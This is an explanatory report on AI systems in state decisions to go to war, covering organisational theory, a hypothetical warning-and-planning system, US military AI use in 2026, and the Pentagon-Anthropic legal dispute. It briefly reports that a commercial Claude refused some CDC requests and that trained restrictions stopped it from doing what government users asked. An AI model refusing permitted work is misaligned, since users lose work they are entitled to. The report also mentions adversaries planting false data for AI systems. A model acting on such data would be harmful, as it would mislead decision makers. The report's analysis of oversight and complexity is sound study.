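# AI-Human Hybrid Organisations in Decisions to Use Military Force: Complexity, Oversight and Predictability

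## What is an AI-human hybrid organisation for deciding on the use of force?

An AI-human hybrid organisation is a decision-making body in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems work alongside people, doing some of the sensing, analysing, advising or acting. The term comes from Osonde Osoba, a researcher who has worked for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. He applies it to the military bodies that take part in a state's decision to go to war. Political leaders, commanders, intelligence analysts, lawyers and officials contribute to that decision. They have used computers for decades, for example in missile warning. Machine-learning systems, which make predictions from patterns in large amounts of data, could take over more of the work, from spotting a threat to drawing up a response.

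This report concerns the resort to force, meaning a state's decision to begin using armed force against another state or group. Law and ethics treat this decision separately from how a state fights once a war has begun. The United Nations Charter prohibits the resort to force, with explicit exceptions such as self-defence, while international humanitarian law governs conduct in war. Philosophers in the just war tradition call the first subject *jus ad bellum* and the second *jus in bello*. Most writing on military AI concerns conduct in war, either weapons that select their own targets or software that recommends targets to a human operator. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue for more attention to the earlier, strategic decision whether to use force at all.

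Much of the literature on that earlier decision comes from one project, "Anticipating the Future of War", which ran from 2022 to 2025 with a grant from Australia's Department of Defence. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, led the project and convened its two workshops with Steven E. Miller of Harvard University. The 22 researchers came from fields including political science, law, engineering, philosophy and mathematics. They published two journal special issues, each with an article by Osoba. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine (2025) used the results to advise the Australian government on four topics: the displacement of human judgement, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, the opacity of AI systems, and their effects on organisations and chains of command.

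The project is concerned more with AI's future role than with its current one. Erskine and Miller introduced the first special issue in 2024 with *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, which described AI's influence on decisions to start wars as limited and indirect, and predicted that it would become more direct. In 2026 they still called this prediction speculative, but they also thought the change was inevitable because AI had already spread to many other kinds of decisions and states fear falling behind their adversaries.

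### Who takes part in the decision

States differ in how they decide to use force, but the Cuban missile crisis shows the usual participants. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and after a week of deliberation President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) reconstructs what each part of the government contributed to the decision.

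Intelligence analysts established that there was a problem. They drew on shipping records, refugees' reports, agents in Cuba and photographs from U-2 spy planes, most of which were slow to arrive or unreliable. The CIA's file of reports about missiles in Cuba was five inches thick for 1959 alone, though the Soviet Union had not yet sent any arms to the island. An agent's sighting usually took ten days to reach Washington. In September 1962 the analysts already had several accurate signs of the missiles but still estimated that the Soviet Union would not send them.

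Senior commanders advised on what force could achieve. A "surgical" air strike at first appealed to the ExCom, Kennedy's circle of advisers, until the Air Force told them that it could not guarantee the destruction of every missile. Destroying the Soviet and Cuban means of retaliation as well would have required at least 500 sorties. Legal advice mainly concerned the blockade, which might have violated the UN Charter unless two thirds of the Organization of American States voted for it. Ministers spoke for their departments, the State Department on diplomacy and Defense on military security. Kennedy had to weigh all of this together with matters that no department was responsible for, such as whether the United States could justify launching a surprise attack like the one it had suffered at Pearl Harbor.

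A legislature's role in decisions to use force depends on the country's constitution. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered military action without a declaration, and the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the version of the project's report that Erskine submitted to the United Nations, a state's political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies are responsible for the resort to force, and guidance from an AI system does not reduce that responsibility.

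### Allison's organisational-process model

People who explain such a crisis usually treat the state as one person: the United States wanted the missiles gone, compared its options and chose the blockade. Allison called this the rational policy model and thought that it hid a good deal. In his organisational-process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, and an act of state is the output of their routines. He compared the situation to a chess game. An observer who sees only the board will assume that a single player is moving the pieces, when in fact several semi-independent organisations may each be moving their own set according to standard procedures. (He added another model, bureaucratic politics, which explains the same events by bargaining among the people at the top.)

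Routines determine what leaders learn and when. Kennedy had a week to think because the intelligence agencies' routines put a U-2 over western Cuba on 14 October. He doubted that he would have chosen as prudently if the photographs had come a week later. Routines also limit leaders' options. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilisation of the Russian army or none, because the army had no procedure for a partial one. Allison writes that leaders "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control" the organisations beneath them.

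Allison offered these propositions as tendencies and acknowledged that few detailed studies of government organisations existed to support them. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected to their implication for democracy, which is that voters gain little by replacing a leader if the same procedures trap every leader. The missile crisis suggests that procedures constrain leaders without fully trapping them. Organisations supplied the timing, the facts and the feasible options, but Kennedy and his advisers turned down an air strike that was open to them, partly on moral grounds. The model has nevertheless lasted, and Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis, recognises its influence and records its newer name, "organization behavior".

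If Allison is even partly right, an AI system can affect a decision without having any authority over it. Software that supplies warnings or drafts options operates where organisations do most to shape what a leader can choose.

### Two routes for AI into the decision

Erskine and Miller describe two general ways in which AI could contribute to a resort to force. One is the decision-support system, software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Such a system might estimate how likely the troops on a border are to attack, or compare the probable results of a blockade and an air strike. It may replace some people lower in the decision-making chain, but no action follows unless a person takes or approves the decision. This is usually called having a human in the loop.

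The other route is automated self-defence, in which a government authorises a system in advance to respond to an attack without a human decision at the time. Erskine and Miller mention automated responses to cyber attacks, and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate without either government intending it. The advantage is speed, since an attack may leave people no time to confer. But whoever sets the conditions for a response has to foresee the circumstances in which the system will encounter them. Governments have shown very little interest in automating the use of nuclear weapons, even though guaranteed retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence.

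People still make a decision in the automated route, but they make it earlier. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) insist that if an AI system ever made an actionable decision to use force, it would be because a human had allowed it to, and that human would remain liable. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams are engineers at the Australian National University who treat the subject as a problem of safety in complex systems.

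### The hybrid as a complex adaptive system

Osoba's term covers the whole organisation, not only the analyst using the software. An engineer would call such an organisation a sociotechnical system, meaning people, procedures and machines that work towards one purpose and have to be analysed together. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* applies the same idea to targeting, where technology, humans and institutions must work together before anyone uses a weapon.

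The boundaries of such a system are not obvious. Assaad and Williams point out that a machine-learning model is already the product of another sociotechnical system, which includes the people who collected and labelled the data and those who designed the training. A defence ministry that adopts the model takes on the consequences of their choices, and some of them may have been working on a civilian product. One government may also use many AI systems. Erskine and Miller give the example of American intelligence, which consists of 18 civilian and military organisations that often regard one another as rivals. If each adopts its own AI, a president could receive competing machine-generated assessments during a crisis, or a single assessment that keeps only what the assessments have in common.

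Osoba's two articles, "A Complex-Systems View on Military Decision Making" (2024) and "AI governance for military decision making" (2025), are about how such an organisation adjusts. Osoba classes military decision-making institutions as complex adaptive systems. The many parts of such a system adjust to one another, so that the whole behaves in ways that no single part does, which is called emergent behaviour. In a market, for example, traders respond to prices that their own trades have moved. Similarly, in a ministry, analysts learn which reports the minister reads, the minister learns whose forecasts to discount, and after a while the official procedure describes only part of what happens.

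Osoba writes, in a summary for Erskine's report, that these institutions are undergoing a "massive shock" as they adapt to AI. Suppose an intelligence service installs software that can produce a threat assessment in minutes. Analysts who used to write assessments now review them. Commanders come to expect several a day, lawyers have less time for each, and an adversary who learns of the software starts planting false data for it to pick up. Nobody designed the resulting organisation, and testing the software alone would reveal little about it.

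Osoba expects both gains and losses from combining humans and machines. Because they handle information differently, an organisation can use this cognitive diversity to decide more efficiently, but an enemy can also exploit it to corrupt the flow of information. Osoba sees deskilling, the loss of human skill at a task that a machine has taken over, as the downside of useful specialisation. Osoba also doubts that technical explanations of an AI system's output will settle questions of accountability, and proposes a governance standard to help address them.

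This is hard to reconcile with Allison, who found that organisations change slowly, that new programmes are mostly small adaptations of old ones, and that dramatic change comes only after a major crisis. A defence ministry of the kind he described would fit AI into its existing routines and change little. Osoba thinks that competition between states is pushing militaries to adopt AI, which would explain rapid change without a major crisis. Each account could be true of different parts of the same government. Osoba reasons largely by analogy with other complex adaptive systems, so the idea of a shock is more useful for deciding what to look for in a particular ministry than for measuring how much any ministry has changed.

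### An imagined warning-and-options system

Assaad and Williams knew of no AI-enabled decision-support system in direct use for resort-to-force decisions, although AI contributed indirectly through intelligence work. They therefore devised a hypothetical system based on real events and technology. They took the need to detect small signs of conflict from the missile crisis, and also drew on the 1983 Petrov incident, in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false. Another model was Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza.

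The system contains three sets of AI models, which have different jobs:

- **Warning models** process data from a widely distributed network of sensors. Their developers trained them on examples that people had labelled, so that they can flag departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches, weapons fire or heavier traffic along strategic routes.
- **Outlier models** work through intelligence data, media reports, policy briefs and transcripts of communications. Nobody has labelled this material in advance. The models look for patterns in it and pick out the items that do not fit.
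- **Planning models** start from a threat analysis based on the output of the warning and outlier models. They combine it with geographic information, data on military resources and the movements of key adversaries, and suggest strategies for using force.

Suppose a neighbouring state moves fuel and troops towards a border. The warning models flag the traffic, and the outlier models pick out an odd cluster of messages from the same region. Both findings go into the threat analysis, which reaches the head of government at about the time the planning models are turning it into a list of possible strikes. The neighbour may be preparing an invasion, but a military exercise would produce many of the same signs.

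The head of government in this example does not have to use the software and still has human advisers. Assaad and Williams treat the software, the decision maker and the surrounding organisation as a single sociotechnical system, and use it to examine three kinds of complexity that AI adds. They also built a weakness into the example by using data on adversary movements that come from civilian sources and that people labelled for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime. A leader, however, would consult the planning models when peace was breaking down.

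Another problem is that the system sends the threat analysis to both the leader and the planning models, so an error in it reaches the leader twice, once in the assessment and again in the options. Agreement between the two does not confirm the assessment, because the planning models started from it, but it might still reassure a leader. In 1962 the intelligence agencies found the missiles and the Air Force evaluated the air strike, so a mistake by one would not automatically have become a mistake by the other. In the imagined system, only the human advisers can provide an independent check.

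## Where is AI already at work in these organisations, and who supplies it?

Several parts of the system that Assaad and Williams imagined now exist. By late 2026 the US military was using AI for staff work, intelligence analysis and planning strikes, with software from a few American companies. Public evidence does not show an AI system directly informing a decision to go to war. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller, like Assaad and Williams, described only indirect use, through intelligence work. Reports on that year's American operations in Venezuela and Iran describe AI helping to plan and fight them, but do not say that it helped decide whether to attack. Direct use could be secret, since governments rarely publish what a leader read before ordering an attack.

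The evidence varies in quality. Court records and official launches establish that the military uses certain systems. Information about what those systems achieve comes mostly from officials and vendors, who have an interest in praising them. Other sources are forecasts of what AI will do.

### Staff work

The most widely available system is GenAI.mil, a website of generative AI tools for employees of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The War Department (2025) announced its launch on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, open to all military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. The department later added versions of Grok and ChatGPT, according to its own news service (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The ChatGPT version is for unclassified, document-heavy work, including planning, policy and logistics,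 and can serve more than three million people. In a memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told staff to use the tools every day and suggested tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

Normally only the employee who asked for the output sees it, and that employee is usually far from any decision on war. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information, so it should contain little of the intelligence that a president would consult in a crisis. It could still have some influence. A planner might use Gemini to summarise a policy paper, a superior might shorten the summary, and a minister might eventually read a sentence that a language model wrote. The launch announcement shows that the tools are available, but not how much people rely on them. It also says that linking Gemini to Google Search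 "dramatically reduces" invented answers, but gives no figures.

### Intelligence and warning

Language models are also used for more sensitive work. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists this among the undisputed facts of a lawsuit described below. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence, support offensive cyber operations and help with some intelligence collection. The Pentagon's security agency cleared the company to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting.

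These facts are good evidence that Claude was used, because the two sides were opponents in court and neither disputed them. They do not show which analysts saw Claude's output or whether any of it reached the White House. Still, AI comes closest to a decision on war in intelligence analysis, because analysts are usually the first to tell a leader about a threat.

There is weaker evidence that these organisations use AI to predict attacks, which is what the warning models do in the imagined system. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have tested machine learning for anticipating an adversary's aggression. One of the reports concerns a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. Even a successful test would not mean that a government had acted on the predictions.

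### Operations in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude during the operation. According to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, the newspaper's unnamed sources said that the military had access to Claude through the data company Palantir. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) adds that AI reportedly helped with targeting when the United States bombed sites in Caracas. Anthropic, which develops Claude, would not comment on any specific operation, so accounts of Claude's role in the raid rest on anonymous claims. However, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a federal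 appeals court stated that the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with various military operations in 2024.

More is known about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main system was Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data but did not name any system. In remarks reported by DefenseScoop,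 he said humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

Press accounts often exaggerated Claude's part in this. A Pentagon logistics programmer told a local news outlet that the department had built a Claude-based system into "many core operational decisions". Defense One (2026), a news site that covers the US military, considered this misleading because Claude was one component of the larger Maven system at Central Command. AI targeting was not new either. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, identifies the scale and pace of the American and Israeli operations as what seemed new.

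Maven's output goes to commanders and their staffs, who carry out the president's decision. But when an operation starts a conflict, the targeting work can begin before the president decides. Planners must have prepared many of those 1,000 targets before 28 February, while the president could still have decided against war. With AI's help, a military can now offer a president 1,000 strikes in a day, a very different option from the uncertain air strike that Kennedy considered. No public account shows that this affected the decision to attack Iran, but a targeting system could plausibly influence the choice to go to war in this way, though it was never meant to inform that choice.

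### Other countries and expected uses

Outside the United States, the known systems, such as Israel's Lavender, are also mainly for targeting. RUSI writes that AI has become integral to modernising targeting in militaries such as those of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. NATO's communications agency announced in April 2025 that the alliance had bought a version of Maven for its operational command. Commanders in these organisations may see AI-assisted assessments, but that does not show that a cabinet or head of government has used them to decide whether to go to war.

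Some writers expect much more. Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that militaries will compete over the "decision-space", the set of choices open to each side. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), she calls for command structures in which human authority shifts with the speed of events. People would approve each step when escalation is the main risk and only supervise when speed matters more. She presents decision-based AI as a current capability but names no deployed system, so her essay is better evidence of what people in military education recommend than of what any headquarters does.

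### The companies behind the systems

Until recently, several of the companies that now supply the Pentagon refused military work or restricted it. Erskine and Miller trace how this changed:

- **OpenAI** dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In December it formed a partnership with the arms company Anduril, partly to improve air defence.
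- **Anthropic** agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon Web Services.
- **Meta** offered its Llama models to the same kinds of customer that month. Its public policy still prohibited military use, but partners could work under more permissive terms. One of them, Scale AI, adapted Llama for planning military and intelligence operations.
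- **Google** removed commitments from its AI principles in February 2025 that had ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

In June 2025 the US Army also commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels. Erskine and Miller see these changes as a reason to expect AI in decisions on war, because companies were advertising their models for strategic planning and high-level decisions. Palantir, for example, promised that Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses" and help officials to make decisions. These statements show what the companies hoped to sell, and the court record confirms that at least Anthropic made a sale.

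A government that buys a model also depends on the data, connectivity, computing power and skilled workforce behind it. Miah Hammond-Errey, who contributed to Erskine's project, calls these the "architectures of AI". Few defence ministries have all of them. In the 2024 agreement, Anthropic provided the model, Palantir the platform and Amazon the cloud computing, so a problem at any of the three could have affected the analysts who used the system.

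Data are the hardest of these for a customer to check. Sarah Logan, another contributor, argued in a 2024 article on language models in intelligence that agencies cannot inspect the data behind commercial models. This is a problem for analysts, who judge information by its source. In 1962, for example, they could ask whether an agent in Cuba had seen a missile himself or heard about it from a cousin. They cannot check which newspapers, forums or propaganda sites shaped a model's summary of Cuban politics. Testing can reveal some of the resulting errors, but only if the analyst thinks of the right test.

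Suppliers can also change how an organisation's AI behaves by providing a new model. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California court, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed, or read what users type. The model does not drift or degrade by itself either. To update it, Anthropic trains a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Staff who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong may then have to learn this again for the new one.

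Anthropic's usage rules for the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But its commercial models have safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. An intelligence service that met similar refusals during a crisis might not have time for that.

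### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict between a government and an AI supplier so far began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause permitting this into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

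Neither restriction would have stopped Claude from assessing a foreign threat or comparing options for a president. The ban on autonomous warfare might have affected automated self-defence, depending on how the two sides interpreted it. The Pentagon, however, cared more about the principle than the particular uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. That arrangement would have given a private company a place in some military decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

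On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence contracts, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day and completed the formal steps in early March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

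The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Maven with Claude inside it. The Washington Post observed, in a report reprinted as The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), that the Pentagon could find the tool hard to give up. Civilian agencies moved faster to stop using Anthropic's models. Within days the Treasury had removed them, State Department officials had instructions to cancel everything with the company, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work involving Claude. A disagreement over two contract terms had changed the tools of several departments that advise a president on war.

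Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, whose definitions of a supply-chain risk are similar but not identical. Section 3252, which applies to national security systems, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person", including anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function.

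On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic under section 3252. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which the judge found hard to believe, partly because Michael had written to Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to agreement. Officials had also discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

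The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. They reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The lack of a remote switch was not decisive, they found, because Anthropic influences Claude by training each new version. Bot Mutiny's blog report on the ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quotes them as writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges assumed that Anthropic meant well but held that the law did not require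 a bad motive.

The majority is right that a military that wants current models has to accept new ones, and that whoever trains them has a large influence on what they will and will not do. But this is equally true of Google, OpenAI and every other supplier, so it does not explain why Anthropic's influence was a special danger. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon about its limits and refused to remove them. The Pentagon also had some protection because it tested each new model itself, and the California court noted that the government had not explained in the record why these tests would be inadequate.

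Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had intended the 2018 law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling may discourage companies from stating what their models cannot safely do, which defence organisations need to know.

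On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

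## Why does adding AI make the organisation more complex?

A defence ministry that adopts an AI model also takes on a supplier, a cloud provider, a testing team and a contract. Complexity comes from the way such parts affect one another, not from their number alone. A payroll office can employ hundreds of people and remain easy to understand because they all do the same few things. Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Command and Control in the Future*, treat military command as an adaptive sociotechnical system but acknowledge that complexity has no agreed definition.

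Assaad and Williams distinguish three kinds of complexity that AI could add to a decision on the use of force: interactive and nonlinear complexity, software complexity, and dynamic complexity. The categories overlap (poor data labels are a problem in two of them), but each covers a different weakness in the imagined warning-and-options system.

### Errors that spread between linked parts

Interactive complexity grows with the number of connections between components. Assaad and Williams include components inside an AI system, such as code and sensors, and outside it, such as the networks it depends on and the questions its users type. These components depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause faults in several others. The complexity is also nonlinear when an effect is not directly or proportionately related to its cause, which makes faults slow to find and repair.

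Suppose one roadside sensor in the imagined system stops transmitting for a day and then sends all its stored readings at once. The warning models detect a surge in traffic, the surge is included in the threat analysis, and the planning models generate a recommendation to strike a fuel depot 50 kilometres away. An official who doubts the recommendation will probably ask about the depot, not the sensor. If the whole sensor network had failed, someone would have noticed and called a technician. The smaller fault does more damage because the delayed readings look like a real surge in traffic.

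As a system grows, the number of pairs of components that might affect each other grows faster than the number of components. In a system of *n* components, each could have a link to *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, where dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Going from 10 components to 15 therefore more than doubles the number of possible links, from 45 to 105.

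This is an upper bound, because no real organisation connects every part to every other part. Fifteen offices in a strict hierarchy, where each reports to one superior, have only 14 links. The imagined system has nine main components: the sensor network, the text sources, the three sets of models, the planning data, the threat analysis, the leader and the human advisers. These could have up to 36 links between them, but the description by Assaad and Williams implies only nine. There may also be links that no diagram would show. For example, if one company supplied both the sensor readings and the planning data, its mistake would affect both.

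The number of links does not measure risk. Removing an independent adviser, for example, would reduce the number of links but increase the danger, because mistakes would be harder to catch. Risk depends more on what passes along a link, how fast, and whether anyone can stop it. The same caution applies to variety, the number of different states a system can be in. *The Future of Command and Control* (Niven and Capewell, 2023), a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that counting components and relationships is not an easy way to measure it.

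### Outputs that are hard to explain

Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early ones relied heavily on decision trees, which specialists wrote by hand and could read afterwards. A machine-learning model instead adjusts itself to its training data, then gives the answer those data make most likely. This causes what Assaad and Williams call software complexity, in which the output is a statistical prediction and the calculation behind it is too intricate for a person to follow.

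Warning models might put the probability of an attack at 70% on Tuesday and 85% on Wednesday because the neighbour moved more troops, or because clouds cleared and satellite images showed troops who had been there all week. Staff can list the input data, but they may not be able to tell which item raised the number.

The outlier models pose a harder problem because their purpose is to find unexpected items. Assaad and Williams observe that people may struggle to tell whether an unexpected output is an error, an anomaly or an unusual but genuine case. A mistranslated message or a corrupted file departs from the usual pattern, as does a secret order to mobilise, so the models' mistakes can look just like their successes.

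Assaad and Williams illustrate the importance of interpretation with the case of Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer in a submarine near Cuba during the missile crisis. American depth charges were exploding around the submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo. They argue that the crew would have used the torpedo if Arkhipov had interpreted the explosions differently. An officer can at least reason about such evidence, for example by asking whether ships trying to sink the submarine would keep missing. An adviser given a probability of 85% by an AI system has much less to question, and a leader has little to offer when asked for a legal or moral justification of the decision.

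Statistical predictions are least reliable when new data differ from the training data, which is likely in a crisis. An adversary may also make prediction harder on purpose. In the "grey zone" between peace and war, states use coercion that stays below the level likely to provoke a conventional military response, and they often hide who is responsible. A model trained to separate peace from conflict must put such actions in one category, even if the governments involved disagree about which is correct. Assaad and Williams think a ministry may be unable to test the software realistically until it has made a real decision and seen the consequences.

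However, not every part of an AI system is obscure. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking data and social media posts. Machine-learning models detect vehicles and analyse text, and Palantir says users can write their own rules for automatic alerts. An analyst could fully understand a rule that sends an alert when 50 vehicles gather at a crossroads without knowing why the model counted 50.

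### Speed, scale and data of different ages

Assaad and Williams use "dynamic complexity" to mean the effects of speed and scale. AI is developing faster than safety rules and laws can keep up, and it has spread to almost every industry. It also handles more data than any group of people could check. Large technology companies pay workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines to label much of this data, and those workers are unlikely to know the political details of a distant border dispute. Defence organisations may then reuse the data for a purpose the labellers never considered.

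A less obvious problem is that information arrives at different times. Some sensors in the imagined system report every few seconds and others once a day, while intelligence reports and news articles arrive whenever people finish writing them. The fused picture therefore combines observations from different times. If fuel lorries left a border town on Tuesday and troops arrived on Wednesday, a picture that uses Monday's count of lorries will show troops and fuel there together, as they would be before an invasion. The troops and fuel were never there at the same time, although both observations were correct when they were made.

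The analysts of 1962 also worked with old reports, but they could discount a report if they knew its date. Software can record dates, and displaying the age of every item would remove part of the danger. This would not help when an article describes last week's events without saying when they happened. A model's training data are even harder to date, because one prediction may depend on millions of examples from several years.

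Scale is increasing in the armed forces as well as in the software. *Mosaic warfare* means replacing a few expensive platforms with many cheap ones, such as small drones. This kind of force can lose several platforms without collapsing. But *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* points out that this approach also moves complexity upwards, to the people and systems that have to coordinate the platforms and combine their data.

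Allies add their own data. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), a NATO official imagines two member states that have each trained a model on their own satellite images, using their own labels and priorities. The two states send a NATO commander contradictory reports, and the commander has to decide which to use without knowing whether the countries saw different things or only labelled them differently.

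### How one data feed could reach a leader three times

The three kinds of complexity can combine. Suppose that, in the same imagined system, a company uses a model to count lorries near the border from satellite images, and sells the daily counts. Workers labelled the model's training images two years earlier, in peacetime, for customers interested in freight. They used the label "tanker" for both fuel lorries and milk lorries, because those customers did not need to know the difference. The counts reach the ministry two days late.

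1. **Warning models.** The number of tankers on the border road triples in a week. The warning models treat tankers as a sign of military refuelling and flag the change.
2. **Outlier models.** A newspaper buys the same counts and publishes an article about unusual fuel movements, without naming the company. The outlier models pick it out from thousands of ordinary articles.
3. **Threat analysis.** The analysis now contains a sensor warning and a press report that seems to confirm it.
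4. **Planning models.** These combine the threat analysis with the company's records of past traffic, predict where the fuel will be tomorrow, and put a depot near the top of a list of possible strikes.

The leader's briefing therefore contains a warning, apparent confirmation and a target, all from one feed, even though the tankers were carrying milk and most had left before the briefing began.

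The apparent confirmation is dangerous because the sources may not be independent. Two independent sources that are each wrong one time in five will both be wrong one time in 25, but if their errors come from a shared feed, both will be wrong one time in five. A leader who wrongly believes the sources are independent will underestimate the chance that both are wrong by a factor of five.

No component has broken down. The labels suited their original purpose, the newspaper reported a real increase, and each set of models performed its task. To find the mistake, an official would have to trace it back from the depot, through the threat analysis and the newspaper, to the instructions a company gave its labellers two years ago.

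Circular reporting, in which one claim returns by several routes and appears to confirm itself, is a familiar problem in intelligence analysis that predates AI. An analyst could stop it by looking at a single clear photograph of the lorries. But the software can produce this false confirmation in minutes, without recording where each item came from, and it also produces a plan of action that depends on the mistake.

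### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow described failures like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

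Perrow thought that such accidents need both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small faults can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. In a tightly coupled one, a failure in one part can spread before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out its problems. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can see what has gone wrong because the system is simple enough. Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems with both conditions, meaning that they are a property of the system, even if they are rare.

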